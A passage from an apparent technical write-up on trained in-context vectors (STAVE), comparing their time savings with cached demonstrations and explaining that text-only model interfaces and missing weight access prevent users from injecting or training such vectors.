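
All these estimates assume that the model processes the demonstrations again for each query. If it reused a cache of 32 demonstrations instead, STAVE would save only about 44 ms on a 20-token answer, so it would take nearly 1,400 queries to offset each minute of training. With a cache of eight, the time saved may never match the training time, and the reasons to use a vector would be its accuracy, its small size and the space it frees in the context window.

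### Access to the model

Many users can't inject a vector because they reach the model through an interface that accepts and returns only text. *Implicit In-context Learning* lists this as a limitation and names GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 as models where the necessary access may not be available. STAVE changes only the input embeddings, which requires less access than changing activations in the middle of the model, but a text interface doesn't allow that either. Training STAVE's vectors also requires gradients, and therefore the model's weights.

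A provider could extract or train vectors for its customers and store them on its own servers. Without such a service, people who use a model through a text interface have to send demonstrations, and prompt caching is the main way to reduce their cost.
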